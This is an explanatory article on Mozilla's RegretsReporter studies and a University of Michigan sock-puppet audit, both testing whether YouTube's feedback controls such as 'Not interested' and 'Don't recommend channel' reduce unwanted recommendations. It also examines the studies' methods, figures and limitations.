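# Mozilla's studies of whether YouTube's recommendation controls work

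## YouTube's feedback buttons and the 2021 "YouTube Regrets" study

YouTube recommends videos on its homepage and in a sidebar beside whatever is playing. Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, said at the CES trade show in January 2018 that these recommendations accounted for 70% of viewing, Quartz reported. Users can press one of several buttons to reject a recommendation, and YouTube tells them that the buttons influence what they see next.

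Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, has studied how well YouTube's recommendations and feedback buttons serve users. Volunteers supplied the data through a browser extension, RegretsReporter. *YouTube Regrets* (2021) counted videos that volunteers wished they had not watched. In September 2022, Mozilla published *Does This Button Work?*, a randomised test of the buttons.

### How YouTube picks videos

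YouTube began building a recommendation system in 2008. At first it ranked videos by popularity, so someone who watched only cooking videos got the same sports and music clips as everyone else. The present system makes a prediction for each person. YouTube explained in a September 2021 blog post that the software compares a user's viewing with that of people with similar habits and suggests what those people also watch. A tennis fan may get jazz videos because other viewers of the same tennis clips like jazz.

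YouTube has changed the basis of these predictions several times. It relied on clicks until it learned in 2011 that people click on a promising title and then leave. In 2012 it added watch time, and views immediately dropped 20%. Watch time is also an imperfect measure, because people stay up late watching videos they don't much value, so YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars. Only time spent on videos rated four or five stars counts as "valued watchtime". Most viewers never fill in a survey, so YouTube trains a machine learning model on the answers it has to predict everyone else's, and holds back some real answers to check the predictions. It also uses shares, likes and dislikes. According to YouTube's current help pages, the homepage depends mainly on a person's watch history, and the sidebar mainly on the video now playing.

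YouTube's recommendations draw on two kinds of evidence about what people want. A revealed preference is inferred from behaviour. If someone clicked on a video or watched it for twenty minutes, they presumably wanted it. A stated preference is what a person says they want, for instance by answering a survey or pressing a button. The two conflict when someone watches a video to the end and then wishes they hadn't. Engagement, meaning measured use such as clicks, watch time and comments, is plentiful, but it looks much the same whether a viewer is enjoying a video or failing to stop. Stated preferences are scarcer, and YouTube does not always act on them. The company gives the example of a viewer who says they are very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, which it would still rather not recommend.

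YouTube does not disclose how much weight it gives a user's stated preference against hours of contrary behaviour. It says that it follows no set formula and that the importance of each signal varies from user to user. Mozilla points to a 2019 paper in which Google engineers describe balancing engagement against satisfaction, but the paper does not explain how a single button press is used.

### The four feedback controls

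"Dislike" is the thumbs-down under a video that is playing. "Not interested" is in the three-dot menu beside a recommended video's title. After pressing it, a user can choose "Tell us why" and say either that they have already watched the video or that they don't like it. "Don't recommend channel" is in the same menu and applies to everything from that uploader. YouTube's *Manage your recommendations & search results* gives the steps for both. The fourth control is removing a video from the watch history page, after which the video should no longer affect recommendations.

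YouTube says that dislikes and "Not interested" presses help "to inform what to avoid recommending", and that removing a video from watch history "may reduce the chance of similar recommendations". It does not promise that any of these actions will stop similar recommendations.

The controls have changed little since Mozilla studied them. In August 2026, Engadget's *Stop getting bad YouTube recommendations with 4 simple steps* still recommended the first three, but warned that rejected recommendations may return after a while. *Can't Find YouTube's Dislike Button?* (Stinson, 2026) traced rumours that the dislike button had been removed to a change in how YouTube arranges the buttons creators see on their own videos. However, YouTube has announced that it is retiring the button on Shorts, its feed of brief vertical clips, in favour of the two menu options, which it calls "more precise".

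In 2020 Simply Secure, a design organisation now known as Superbloom, opened a new YouTube account and worked with Mozilla to map the ways a user could change the site's recommendations. YouTube claimed that its Settings page let people choose what they saw, but Superbloom found no control there that did so. The controls that did exist appeared beside videos already on the screen, so users could not exclude unwanted videos before YouTube showed them.

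Some of the wording was also unclear. After a user pressed "Not interested" and gave a reason, YouTube said it would "tune" their recommendations, so they had to guess whether they had rejected one video, a subject or a style. The confirmation for "Don't recommend channel" was clearer. The designers repeatedly got lost in the history menus, where two separate pages were called "YouTube History" and links with the same label, "My Activity", led to different places.

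This is good evidence about an interface, but it provides little evidence about what the software does after the click. Superbloom calls the confusion an intentional business decision, which its map does not show. It also claims that YouTube counts all engagement equally, including likes and dislikes, but YouTube describes its use of dislikes differently. Superbloom also mistakes Mozilla's 37,380 volunteers for people who had tried the controls, when they had only installed an extension for reporting videos.

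YouTube has since partly addressed one of the complaints. In 2026 it began letting users type a request, such as guided meditations under ten minutes, and building a feed from it. According to PPC Land, this feed runs beside the standard one and does not change it. YouTube says the request expires after 30 days without use. Users who want less of a certain kind of video on the standard homepage still have to reject examples as they appear.

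### From stories to counts

Mozilla came to the subject by asking the public in September 2019 for stories about harmful recommendations. It published 28 of them. A parent wrote that a ten-year-old girl looking for dance videos had come across videos promoting extreme dieting and was now restricting what she ate and drank. Another person had searched for videos about Vikings and received recommendations about white supremacy, as Make Tech Easier recounted. Mozilla later wrote that many of the stories suggested people kept seeing unwanted videos after following YouTube's own steps for avoiding them.

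A collection of stories cannot show how common such experiences are. Mozilla spent a year unsuccessfully pressing YouTube to give independent researchers access to its recommendation data, then released RegretsReporter in September 2020 to collect its own data. The Next Web's *Mozilla needs your help to expose YouTube's recommendation algorithm* (2020) reported YouTube's first response. The company said it welcomed research but found it hard to draw broad conclusions from anecdotes. It also said that more than 30 changes over the previous year had reduced recommendations of "borderline content", its term for videos that come close to breaking its rules.

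The objection about anecdotes was a fair criticism of the 2019 campaign but less so of the extension, which also counted the videos that people did not regret.

Volunteers installed the browser extension in Firefox or Chrome, and Mozilla asked them to use YouTube as they normally would and not to go looking for bad videos. When they came across a video they wished they had not watched, they clicked an icon and filled in a form. Mozilla deliberately gave no definition of a regret. Each report contained the video's title, description, view count and link, and how the volunteer had reached it, such as through a recommendation, a search or a direct link. Volunteers could add a category, a comment and a severity rating. They could also send the last YouTube pages they had loaded, up to five pages from the previous five hours.

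Separately, the extension counted how many videos each volunteer watched, without recording which ones. From this Mozilla calculated a regret rate:

regret rate = (regrets reported ÷ videos watched) × 10,000

"YouTube Regrets" calculated the rate at which volunteers reported videos they watched, for different entry points and countries. Volunteers who never filed a report mattered as much as those who did, because the rate's denominator includes the videos they watched.

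The extension was installed by 37,380 people. Between July 2020 and May 2021, 1,662 of them (4.4%) filed 3,362 reports from 91 countries. Mozilla stopped counting a volunteer's viewing after 56 days without a report, assuming they had stopped taking part. This reduces the viewing counted and so raises the rates, though there is no obvious reason why it should favour searches over recommendations or the reverse. Mozilla also left out two volunteers who had filed 231 and 109 reports, while the next most active had filed 65.

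In June 2021, 41 research assistants at the University of Exeter assessed 1,141 of the reports, about a third. They used a framework that a working group of experts had spent three months preparing from YouTube's Community Guidelines. For each video, the assistants judged whether it should be on YouTube, whether YouTube should recommend it, and, if they answered no to either, which guideline it might break.

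### What the volunteers regretted

The assistants judged that 12.2% of reported videos (95% confidence interval 10.4 to 14.2%) should not be on YouTube or should not appear in its recommendations. Misinformation, including about Covid-19, made up about a third of the videos they categorized. The assistants were not experts in identifying misinformation, and Mozilla presents the classification as their best judgement.

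Most of the press coverage was about videos of this kind, but the same figure means that the assistants had no such objection to nearly nine in ten reported videos. The typical regret was a video that YouTube's rules permit but that a particular person did not want, which is the situation the feedback controls are for.

Mozilla's headline finding was that 71% of regrets came from videos that YouTube had recommended. This figure alone proves very little, because if recommendations supply about 70% of viewing, they will supply about 70% of regrets even when recommended videos are no worse than any others. Casey Newton raised this point in the newsletter *Platformer*, as Tubefilter (2021) noted, and Mozilla's report itself cites Mohan's 70% figure. The two figures are only roughly comparable, since Mohan was describing watch time across the whole site in 2018 and Mozilla was counting reports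 from its own volunteers, but they are close enough to undermine the headline finding.

The comparison of rates is much better evidence. Volunteers reported 13.9 of every 10,000 videos they reached through recommendations, against 9.6 of every 10,000 they reached by searching. Each rate is calculated from its own total, so the volume of recommended viewing doesn't skew the comparison. Mozilla gives the difference as 40%, although it works out to about 45% from the printed rates (13.9 ÷ 9.6 ≈ 1.45). The absolute difference is roughly four regrets per 10,000 videos.

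Hackett (2021), in *YouTube video recommendations stir regrets, Mozilla finds*, thought it unsurprising that people were less likely to regret videos they had searched for. YouTube can infer what someone wants at that moment more directly from a search than when it recommends a video. The rates therefore show that these volunteers regretted recommended videos more often than searched ones, but not that YouTube's algorithm is worse than another would be. People who had joined a project about recommendations may also have been quicker to report a recommended video.

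Mozilla found some support for its measure in YouTube's figure that about 17 of every 10,000 views go to videos that break the site's rules. The regret rate for recommendations was no higher than that. This is weak support, because the two rates count different things and the assistants objected to only about one in eight of the reported videos.

Volunteers in countries where English is the primary language regretted 11.0 of every 10,000 videos they watched. Volunteers elsewhere regretted 17.5, about 60% more, and the rate was above 20 in Brazil, Germany and France. The confidence intervals are narrow and do not overlap. Mozilla suspects that YouTube polices other languages less well. As further evidence, it reports that among the videos the assistants objected to, 36% of those in other languages concerned the pandemic, compared with 14% of those in English. It acknowledges that people in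 different countries may just report videos differently. The rates are also based on where volunteers connected from, so they do not fully support Mozilla's heading that "non-English speakers" fare worst.

In 43.3% of the cases where a volunteer had sent a trail leading to a recommended regret, the assistants found the video completely unrelated to the earlier ones. One volunteer went from an Art Garfunkel music video to a recommendation for a video "exposing" the moderator of a Trump debate. Another mostly watched wilderness survival videos and complained of constant recommendations for extreme right-wing channels. A trail of five pages is too short to establish that such recommendations were "unprovoked", as Mozilla calls them, because YouTube draws on a much longer watch history and on the habits of similar viewers. If fans of survival videos often watch right-wing channels too, the software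 was working as the company describes, even though this volunteer did not want the videos.

The reported videos had a median of 5,794 views a day, compared with 3,312 for the other videos in the volunteers' trails. By June 2021, 189 of the recommended regrets, around 9%, were no longer on YouTube. Together they had collected 160 million views before they came down. Some had broken the site's rules, and others were removed for copyright reasons or taken down by the uploader. In nearly 40% of cases, YouTube gave no reason.

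### Limits, and YouTube's reply

Mozilla concedes that its volunteers may not resemble YouTube's users in general, that many things affect whether a person reports a video, and that different volunteers meant different things by regret. The study was also observational, so it could not establish why YouTube recommended any given video. Pollack Media's *YouTube recommendations serve up most videos viewers wish they'd never seen* adds that the extension worked only in desktop browsers, while mobile devices account for more than 70% of the time people spend watching YouTube. Mozilla also has its own interests in the matter, since Firefox competes with Google's Chrome and Google is one of Mozilla's largest sources of revenue.

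YouTube replied on the day of publication. A spokesperson said the company had made over 30 changes in the past year to reduce harmful recommendations, and that borderline content from recommendations now made up "significantly below 1%" of consumption, according to the statement printed in The Next Web's *YouTube recommends videos that violate the platform's own policies, study finds* (2021). YouTube questioned Mozilla's definition of "regrettable" and said it could not review the data because Mozilla had not shared the full dataset. It also said its own surveys showed that users were satisfied, Tubefilter reported.

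The complaint about the definition is partly fair, though Mozilla left the term open on purpose. The figure on borderline content measures how much people watch of what YouTube classes as borderline, not how often they regret what they watch, and most of the videos the volunteers regretted may not have been in that class. As for the surveys, users can be satisfied overall and still regret one video in several hundred, so both sides may have been right.

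Neither side had evidence about the buttons. The first version of RegretsReporter did not track whether a volunteer had pressed "Dislike" or "Not interested", or what YouTube recommended afterwards. Mozilla's report called for more controls and plainer labels, such as one stating that a button blocks future recommendations from a channel, but plainer labels help only if the buttons work as described. Mozilla's *Browser extension investigates whether people receive unwanted recommendations, even after opting out* (2021) announced a new version of the extension that December to test whether pressing the buttons changes what YouTube recommends.

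## The 2022 experiment on four buttons

The new version of RegretsReporter put a button labelled "Stop Recommending" on every video player and every recommended video. In *Does This Button Work?*, Ricks and McCrosky (2022) used the extension to run a randomised experiment on YouTube's own controls. When a participant pressed the button to reject a video, random assignment determined which signal, if any, the extension sent YouTube on their behalf.

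The extension placed each participant in one of six groups with equal probability. In four groups, each press of the button sent YouTube the signal assigned to that group: "Dislike", "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or removal from watch history. In the control group, the button looked the same but sent nothing. The sixth group never saw the button, so that Mozilla could check whether having it led people to give more feedback.

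If someone rejects a vaccine-sceptical video and YouTube recommends five more like it over the next month, the button may still have reduced such recommendations, because YouTube might have recommended ten without the press. Researchers can't observe the same person both sending and not sending the signal, so they assign people to groups at random. This makes the groups similar on average in their tastes and viewing habits, so the control group's recommendations can be used to estimate what the other groups would have seen if their presses had sent nothing. Mozilla compares the control group's button, which sends no signal, to the placebo in a medical trial.

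The control group also had to reject videos. People who reject a video have often been getting others like it, so comparing them with people who had rejected nothing would have confused the effect of the button with the reason for pressing it.

Participants knew they were in an experiment. According to Mozilla's privacy notice, pressing the extension's button might send no feedback, and YouTube's own buttons would still work as usual. The extension also recorded when people used YouTube's buttons.

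Between 2 December 2021 and 26 June 2022, 22,838 people opted in to the study. Mozilla removed 116 of them as bots, scripts or very unusual users. The remaining 22,722 received 567,880,195 recommendations, or about 25,000 each. Only 6,147 participants, roughly a third of those who had the button, rejected at least one video, and they made 30,314 rejections in total. The evidence on the four controls comes only from these 6,147 people, about 1,200 per group.

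### Deciding whether two videos are similar

Mozilla paired each rejected video with every video that YouTube later recommended to the same person. If someone rejected a vaccine video and then received a cat video, a music video and another vaccine video, that made three pairs, and the last was a bad recommendation. For each group:

bad recommendation rate = pairs that are bad recommendations ÷ all pairs assessed

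This simple total gives more weight to people who rejected many videos or used YouTube heavily. Mozilla also tried averaging by rejected video and by participant, and found no meaningful difference.

Deciding what counted as similar was the difficult part. Two videos about different computer games may look alike to someone who dislikes games and quite different to a player. Mozilla wrote a policy that listed several kinds of similarity, such as the same subject matter or similar political opinions, and hired 24 graduate students at the University of Exeter to apply it. The students saw the title, thumbnail and other details of both videos in each pair and could click through to watch them. They labelled 75% of the 44,434 pairs acceptable, 22% bad and 3% unsure.

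Each student had 20 hours for the work, or about 39 seconds a pair, so they can't have watched much of most videos. The videos were also in 102 languages, and the students sometimes relied on translation tools. Their judgments are probably good enough for spotting that two videos are both about the war in Ukraine, but they are less reliable for telling whether two political commentators hold the same opinion.

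The students could label only a small fraction of the 162,983,496 video pairs that Mozilla had enough information to analyse, so Mozilla trained a language model on their labels to assess the rest. The model compared the two videos' titles, descriptions and transcripts, took account of whether they came from the same channel, and produced a probability that the pair was similar. It did not use the pictures or sound. It processed at most 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, so it used only the opening of a long transcript.

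Mozilla's *YouTube video semantic similarity model (WT = with transcripts)* reports the model's performance on labelled pairs that Mozilla had held back from training. The model agreed with the students on 93% of them. It found 91% of the pairs they had labelled similar, but about one in five of the pairs it identified as similar did not have that label. Mozilla described the model as "highly effective" when releasing it to other researchers, but wrote in its account of the method that the model was "still not quite accurate enough" for the subtle differences in this study.

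Both descriptions can be right. By the model's estimate, bad recommendations made up about 2.3% of the control group's pairs. A button that prevented 12% of them would lower that rate by less than 0.3 percentage points. If the model wrongly flags even a small share of the harmless pairs in every group, those errors dilute a difference of that size.

Mozilla therefore based its published comparison of the four buttons on the students' labels, using at most 44,434 labelled pairs. The 2.3% figure comes from the model. The study's publicity gives the number of "videos analyzed" as 567,880,195, which is the number of recommendations the extension recorded.

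### How much each button prevented

On the study's summary page, Mozilla's *Does this button work?*, "Don't recommend channel" comes out best, preventing 43% of bad recommendations. Removing a video from watch history prevented 29%, "Dislike" 12% and "Not interested" 11%. The share prevented is the fall in the bad recommendation rate relative to the control group:

share prevented = (control group's rate − button group's rate) ÷ control group's rate

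Tubefilter's *Does disliking a video keep it out of your YouTube recommendations?* (2022) lists the rate for each group but wrongly describes the control group's 39% as a share of participants.

| Signal sent to YouTube | Bad recommendation rate | Share prevented, from these rates | Share prevented, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 39% | | |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 22% | (39 − 22) ÷ 39 = 44% | 43% |
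| Removal from watch history | 28% | (39 − 28) ÷ 39 = 28% | 29% |
| "Dislike" | 35% | (39 − 35) ÷ 39 = 10% | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 35% | (39 − 35) ÷ 39 = 10% | 11% |

The small mismatches are consistent with rounding the rates to whole numbers. The one-point gap between "Dislike" and "Not interested" is too small to rank them. The other gaps are much larger, and every button worked better than using none.

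The 39% comes from a Mozilla chart that covers only "high-risk" pairs the students assessed, so it does not mean that two in five of the videos YouTube recommended were unwanted. The students began with random pairs, but for most of the project Mozilla gave them pairs chosen to cover a wide range of predicted similarity, partly because random pairs would have contained few bad recommendations to learn from. Only 22% of all the labelled pairs were bad, and four of the five groups in the chart have rates well above that, so the chart must cover a still riskier selection. Across all pairs, the control group's rate, as estimated by the model, was 2.3%, or about one in 43.

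Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, the chapter of the report with the main results, acknowledges that the rates don't represent all recommendations but calls the comparisons between groups valid. Those comparisons may understate what the buttons did. If the control group has 100 high-risk recommendations, 40 of them bad, and a button stops 20 of the bad ones from appearing, 80 remain, 20 of them bad. The rate falls from 40% to 25%, which counts as 37.5% prevented, although the button prevented half of the bad recommendations. If the button also removed half of the harmless high-risk videos, the rate would stay at 40% and the button would seem to have done nothing. How much this matters depends on how many high-risk videos each button removed altogether. The published percentages are good evidence that the buttons had an effect, and that some had more than others, but weaker evidence of the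 exact size of the effect.

Mozilla could not inspect YouTube's software, but its guess is that the two more effective controls give fairly specific instructions, to leave out a channel or disregard a video, while "Dislike" and "Not interested" express a preference that YouTube can weigh as it likes.

Participants in the watch history group could press "Stop Recommending" on a recommended video that they had never opened, and such a video would not be in their history to remove. If many of the group's rejections were of this kind, the 29% figure may understate how well removal works for videos that people have watched.

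### Channels, pages and time

"Don't recommend channel" is the easiest control to check, because users have a clear idea of what it should do and checking it doesn't require judging whether videos are similar. About 0.4% of later recommendations in the control group came from the same channel as the rejected video, compared with about 0.1% in the "Don't recommend channel" group. This suggests that the button removed roughly three-quarters of a channel's recommendations.

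The "Don't recommend channel" button should have removed all recommendations from a rejected channel. At a rate of 0.1%, someone who received 25,000 recommendations after rejecting a channel would still see about 25 from it. Mozilla found the same pattern when it looked only at the first week after a rejection, so the button's effect wasn't simply fading over time. Some participants may have later found and watched a video from the channel, which would give YouTube a reason to recommend the channel again. Mozilla thinks this is unlikely to explain every case, which seems right, but its data could not rule it out.

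"Don't recommend channel" was still the most effective of the four buttons when Mozilla left out every pair in which both videos came from the same channel. Mozilla ran this test because two videos from one channel are often similar, so blocking channels might have fully explained the button's first place. Perhaps people who see less of one channel click on fewer videos of that type, and YouTube gradually changes its estimate of what they like. YouTube may also treat pressing the button as a complaint about more than that channel.

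All four controls had more effect on the homepage than in the sidebar. Mozilla's explanation is that YouTube gives earlier feedback less weight in the sidebar because it already knows what the person is watching. This fits YouTube's own account of the sidebar.

Mozilla also compared recommendations made within one week of a rejection, within four weeks, and later. The effect of the buttons did not change significantly, but bad recommendations became less common overall, possibly because new videos replaced old ones or because YouTube assumes that interests fade. Someone who pressed a button and saw an improvement a month later might have seen some of it anyway. Without a control group, researchers would have attributed the whole improvement to the button.

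### Whether an easier button gets more use

Rejecting a recommendation takes at least two clicks with YouTube's own controls, but took one with Mozilla's button. Participants who had Mozilla's button gave feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos watched, counting use of both Mozilla's and YouTube's buttons, compared with about 37 times in the group without it.

That difference was not statistically significant, because a few people pressed buttons far more than everyone else. When Mozilla restricted the comparison to participants who had given feedback no more than 50 times, the rates were 50 and 23 per 1,000, and the difference was strongly significant. A weakness of this restriction is that it selects people by how much feedback they gave, which the button was supposed to change. Still, the ratio was about the same either way, and halving the number of clicks could plausibly have this effect.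 People who had the button did not watch significantly fewer videos, so there was no sign that it interfered with their viewing.

The participants had installed an extension to give feedback on YouTube, so the general public might use a similar button much less.

### What participants reported

Mozilla also invited people to complete a survey when they installed the extension, and received 2,757 responses between December 2021 and April 2022. Mozilla asked them to describe a time they had tried to control their recommendations, then sorted the written answers into categories. Because people answered when they installed the extension, most were presumably describing YouTube's own controls rather than Mozilla's button.

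In Mozilla's survey chapter, *‘Nothing changed’*, 39.3% of those who had used YouTube's controls said their recommendations had not changed at all, 27.6% said their recommendations had changed, and 23.0% described mixed results. These percentages exclude 596 responses that did not mention using the controls. Changes were usually welcome, but one person said the recommendations had changed "in a bad way".

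Among respondents with mixed results, the most common complaint was that unwanted videos disappeared and later returned. Others said that YouTube had stopped recommending a channel but offered nearly identical videos from other channels, or that progress took constant effort. One respondent had cut music theory videos from half of the homepage to about a sixth and was still rejecting them.

Many people had worked out their own methods. They searched for subjects they wanted YouTube to recommend, opened separate accounts, or logged out before watching something they didn't want to affect their recommendations. Some avoided videos they would have enjoyed because they feared YouTube would recommend many more like them, so YouTube had less information about what they liked.

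The experiment found that all four buttons had some effect, and about half of the respondents who had used the controls reported at least some change in their recommendations. Mozilla's summary page is therefore inaccurate when it states that people feel the controls do not change their recommendations at all, and when it adds, "They're right." Mozilla's claim that even the best button prevented less than half of bad recommendations is better supported.

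The summary page also describes one participant's recommendations. On 8 December 2021 this person rejected a video about what happened to the bones of a grandmother who ate cookie dough for lunch every week. The rejection was sent to YouTube as a removal from watch history. Over the next three months YouTube recommended dozens of similar videos, including ones about a dad who drank a snow globe, a man who swallowed a fishbone and a bitcoin miner with heatstroke. At one point it recommended the cookie dough video again.

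This case illustrates the problem but doesn't show how often it happens, because Mozilla chose it. The timeline also leaves out what the participant watched in those months. Removing one video from a history that still contained several similar ones would do little to stop YouTube from recommending more.

### How well the design holds up

The participants were adult volunteers who had installed an extension from Mozilla, an organisation critical of YouTube, so they may not have been typical of YouTube's users. But because they were assigned to groups at random, every group contained the same sort of volunteer, and their enthusiasm or annoyance cannot explain why one button did better than another. The buttons could have a larger or smaller effect for people with different habits, but there is no obvious reason why "Don't recommend channel" would work only for Mozilla's supporters.

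Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, praised the experiment's large sample and use of real people, but were concerned that participants who had rejected a video could still watch similar ones and could press YouTube's own buttons as well as Mozilla's. The three University of Michigan researchers ran their own test with sock puppets, which are automated accounts that imitate users.

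Participants' later viewing doesn't create a false difference between the groups. Someone who rejects a football video on Monday and watches three on Tuesday has given YouTube a good reason to recommend football, but the control group had people like this in about the same proportion. If a button leads people to watch fewer similar videos because they see fewer of them, that is part of the button's effect. Random assignment can't show, however, that every remaining bad recommendation was unwanted. Mozilla acknowledges that some of the 22% left after "Don't recommend channel" may have been videos that participants had since shown an interest in.

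Participants' use of YouTube's own buttons is a bigger problem. The group without Mozilla's button used them about 37 times per 1,000 videos. If the control group did much the same, it was already suppressing some unwanted videos, and its rate was lower than it would have been with no feedback. Likewise, someone in the "Dislike" group could open YouTube's menu and choose "Don't recommend channel". Both habits would reduce the differences between the groups and make the buttons seem less effective. Random assignment ensures that the groups started with similar habits, but those habits could diverge during the experiment. A person whose presses had no visible effect might use YouTube's menu more often or stop giving feedback. The experiment measured the effect of adding one signal to whatever else people were doing, which is useful to know but is not the effect of that signal alone.

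It is also debatable what one press should achieve. Mozilla counted any recommendation that was too similar to a rejected video as bad, no matter how much later it came. In one of its examples, a participant rejected a Fox News clip of Tucker Carlson on Justin Trudeau and then received a Carlson clip on transgender people. A viewer tired of Carlson would call that a failure, but one tired only of hearing about Trudeau might not. YouTube objects to the definition. Mozilla concedes that one press perhaps shouldn't suppress a whole subject for good, but replies that YouTube offers no other tools for avoiding unwanted recommendations, so people are entitled to expect these to work.

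A narrower definition would have lowered the rate in every group, including the control group, but the published figures are not enough to determine whether the share prevented would have gone up or down. Participants who rejected anything did so about five times on average, on subjects of their choice, so the results describe fairly light use of the buttons. By contrast, Liu and colleagues had each of their automated accounts apply one method repeatedly to a single topic.

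## A University of Michigan audit with a different ranking

"Not interested" was the least effective control in Mozilla's experiment but the most effective in the test that Liu and colleagues ran in August 2022, about two months after Mozilla finished collecting data. It removed an average of 88% of unwanted recommendations from the YouTube homepage, while "Don't recommend channel" removed 49%. In their 2024 paper, they call "Not interested" a "clear winner".

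### Forty videos, then forty attempts to remove them

The researchers used sock puppets, each with its own Google account and an empty viewing history. Each sock puppet watched 40 videos on one topic, for up to 30 minutes apiece, so that YouTube would start recommending more videos on that topic. The topics were the alt-right, antitheism (atheists who actively criticise religion), the US political left and the US political right. The videos came from lists of channels that earlier researchers had compiled.

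Each account then tried to get rid of its topic by repeating one strategy 40 times. Some accounts looked on the homepage for a video from a listed channel and, when they found one, pressed "Not interested", pressed "Don't recommend channel", or opened the video and disliked it. If they found none, they refreshed the page, so they pressed a button at most 40 times. Other accounts went back to the videos they had watched and either disliked them or deleted them from their watch history. One group watched politically neutral news instead, and a control group only refreshed the homepage.

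Five accounts tried each of the seven strategies on each topic, for a total of 140, and all but one ran successfully. All the accounts for a topic ran at the same time, and every strategy began from the same five sets of videos. The researchers recorded the top ten recommendations on the homepage and in the sidebar before the accounts watched the videos, after they had watched them, and after the removal attempts. Two researchers then classified the recommended channels by topic.

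After the accounts watched the videos, alt-right recommendations on the homepage rose from 2% to 20%, antitheist ones from 11% to 37%, and those for the two political topics from under 10% to just under 30%. Many came from channels the accounts had never watched. After an account watched 40 left-wing videos, 26% of its homepage recommendations were left-wing videos from new channels, and only 2% were from channels it had already watched. For the alt-right, new channels supplied 5%. The researchers could not tell whether YouTube was holding back new alt-right channels or few were left on the site.

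### What cleared the homepage

The audit measured how far the topic's share of the homepage fell between the end of the viewing and the end of the removal attempts:

relative change = (share after − share before) ÷ share before

With "Not interested", the alt-right share fell from 18% to 0% (−100%), antitheism from 42% to 2% (−95%), the political left from 28% to 10% (−64%) and the political right from 26% to 2% (−92%), for an average of −88%. Each share is based on the top ten recommendations for five accounts, or 50 videos, so the button reduced unwanted recommendations from 57 to seven across the four topics. The paper's separate breakdown by channel has slightly higher final shares for antitheism and the political right, which would make the average about −83%, and "Not interested" would still rank first.

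These percentages are not directly comparable to Mozilla's, which compare each button with a control group at the same point in time. The Michigan audit also had a control group, so Mozilla's formula for the share of recommendations prevented works for it too. At the end, an average of 34% of the control accounts' homepage recommendations were still on the topic, compared with 3.5% for accounts that used "Not interested", so by this formula the button prevented (34 − 3.5) ÷ 34 = 90%.

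| Strategy | Average homepage change, Michigan | Share prevented, calculated from Michigan's figures | Share prevented, Mozilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" | −88% | 90% | 11% |
| Deleting from watch history | −77% | 79% | 29% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | −49% | 47% | 43% |
| Disliking watched videos | −45% | 57% | 12% |
| Watching neutral news | −38% | 53% | not tested |
| Disliking recommended videos | −30% | 41% | 12% |
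| Doing nothing (control) | +32% | | |

Mozilla had a single "Dislike" group, so its 12% appears twice. The calculated column is rough because the groups started with different shares of unwanted videos. The accounts that used "Don't recommend channel" started with a larger share than the control accounts.

Only "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel" produced a statistically significant drop in unwanted videos for all four topics. Deleting did so for three. Each comparison had five accounts, so a strategy had to work on nearly every account to reach significance, which leaves the results for dislikes uncertain. Each of the two dislike strategies ended with more unwanted videos on one topic. The 32% rise in the control group was not significant either.

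The two studies found similar results for "Don't recommend channel", at 47% and 43%. Their results differ for every other control, most of all for "Not interested".

In the audit, "Don't recommend channel" did little beyond blocking the chosen channels. After an account had used it, at most 2% of its homepage came from channels it had blocked, but 16% to 24% came from other channels on the same topic. After an account had used "Not interested", nothing on its homepage came from the rejected channels, and no more than 10% came from others on the topic. "Not interested" in effect filtered out a whole topic, although YouTube told reporters that its controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", as 9to5Google noted.

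No strategy significantly changed the sidebar. Accounts that pressed "Not interested" had 60 on-topic videos among 200 sidebar recommendations beforehand and 62 afterwards. The researchers always recorded the sidebar beside the same on-topic video, and they think the video now playing affects the sidebar more than anything the user has done before. The sidebar beside the left-wing videos was already 41% left-wing before the accounts had watched anything else. An earlier audit had cleared conspiracy videos from the sidebar, but Liu and colleagues point out that it had also switched the playing video from one promoting the conspiracy theory to one debunking it.

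### What users know about the buttons

The researchers also surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube. They kept answers from the 274 who passed every attention check and weighted them by age and gender to match the country's adult YouTube users. About 44% did not know that "Not interested" existed, and 65% did not know about "Don't recommend channel", but 94% knew about "Dislike".

Among people who knew about "Not interested" and had received unwanted recommendations, 83% had used it to try to stop them. Only 38% had used "Dislike" to do this. Those who had tried "Not interested" rated its effectiveness at 3.42 out of 5, compared with 4.10 for "Don't recommend channel", 3.76 for deleting from history and 2.52 for "Dislike".

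This order is much closer to Mozilla's results than to the sock puppets' results, which suggests that Mozilla's ranking describes ordinary use better. The evidence is limited because between 48 and 122 people rated each control, and because people more easily notice that a channel has vanished than that a topic has become less common.

Liu and colleagues conclude that YouTube should make "Not interested" easier to find, and they recommend Mozilla's one-click button as a model. Their advice to use "Not interested" is sound for someone who will press it repeatedly to remove one topic from the homepage. An occasional press is less certain to have much effect.

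### Why the rankings differ

Liu and colleagues say Mozilla's experiment was more realistic than a test with sock puppets can be. But they criticize it for not controlling what participants watched and pressed outside the experiment. They also note that participants could reject videos on any subject, so Mozilla could not measure a button's effect on a well-defined topic. They give these as reasons for running a more controlled test, not as explanations for the opposite rankings. The explanations below are therefore inferences from the two designs, except where a source is named.

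The difference in ranking must come from something that weakens "Not interested" and leaves "Don't recommend channel" almost unchanged. Two differences between the studies would make all the buttons look weaker in Mozilla's, but they can't explain the ranking. Mozilla's main percentages combine the homepage with the sidebar, where the Michigan audit found no effect, and some of Mozilla's participants also used YouTube's own buttons, which reduced the contrast between groups. If these differences had cut the effect of "Not interested" from 90% to 11%, they should also have cut that of "Don't recommend channel" from 47% to about 6%, but Mozilla found 43%. Mozilla also found only a slight difference between the homepage and the sidebar.

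Repetition is the most likely explanation. A sock puppet could press "Not interested" up to 40 times on a single topic, and it had watched only 40 videos. The active participants in Mozilla's *Quantitative study* averaged about five rejections, and most presumably had long viewing histories. Forty rejections of left-wing channels show what a viewer dislikes much more clearly than one or two do.

"Don't recommend channel" depends less on repetition, because a single press identifies what to remove, and that would explain why the two studies agree about it. The reasoning about repetition also fits deletion, since forty deletions removed practically everything a sock puppet had watched, which a few deletions from a long history cannot do. Even so, the accounts that deleted their antitheist videos still had the topic in 24% of their homepage recommendations, down from 32%.

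Later viewing probably matters too. Once a sock puppet started pressing "Not interested", it stopped watching videos. Mozilla's participants kept watching, which may have weakened some buttons more than others. YouTube might disregard an old "Not interested" because of new viewing but continue to block a channel.

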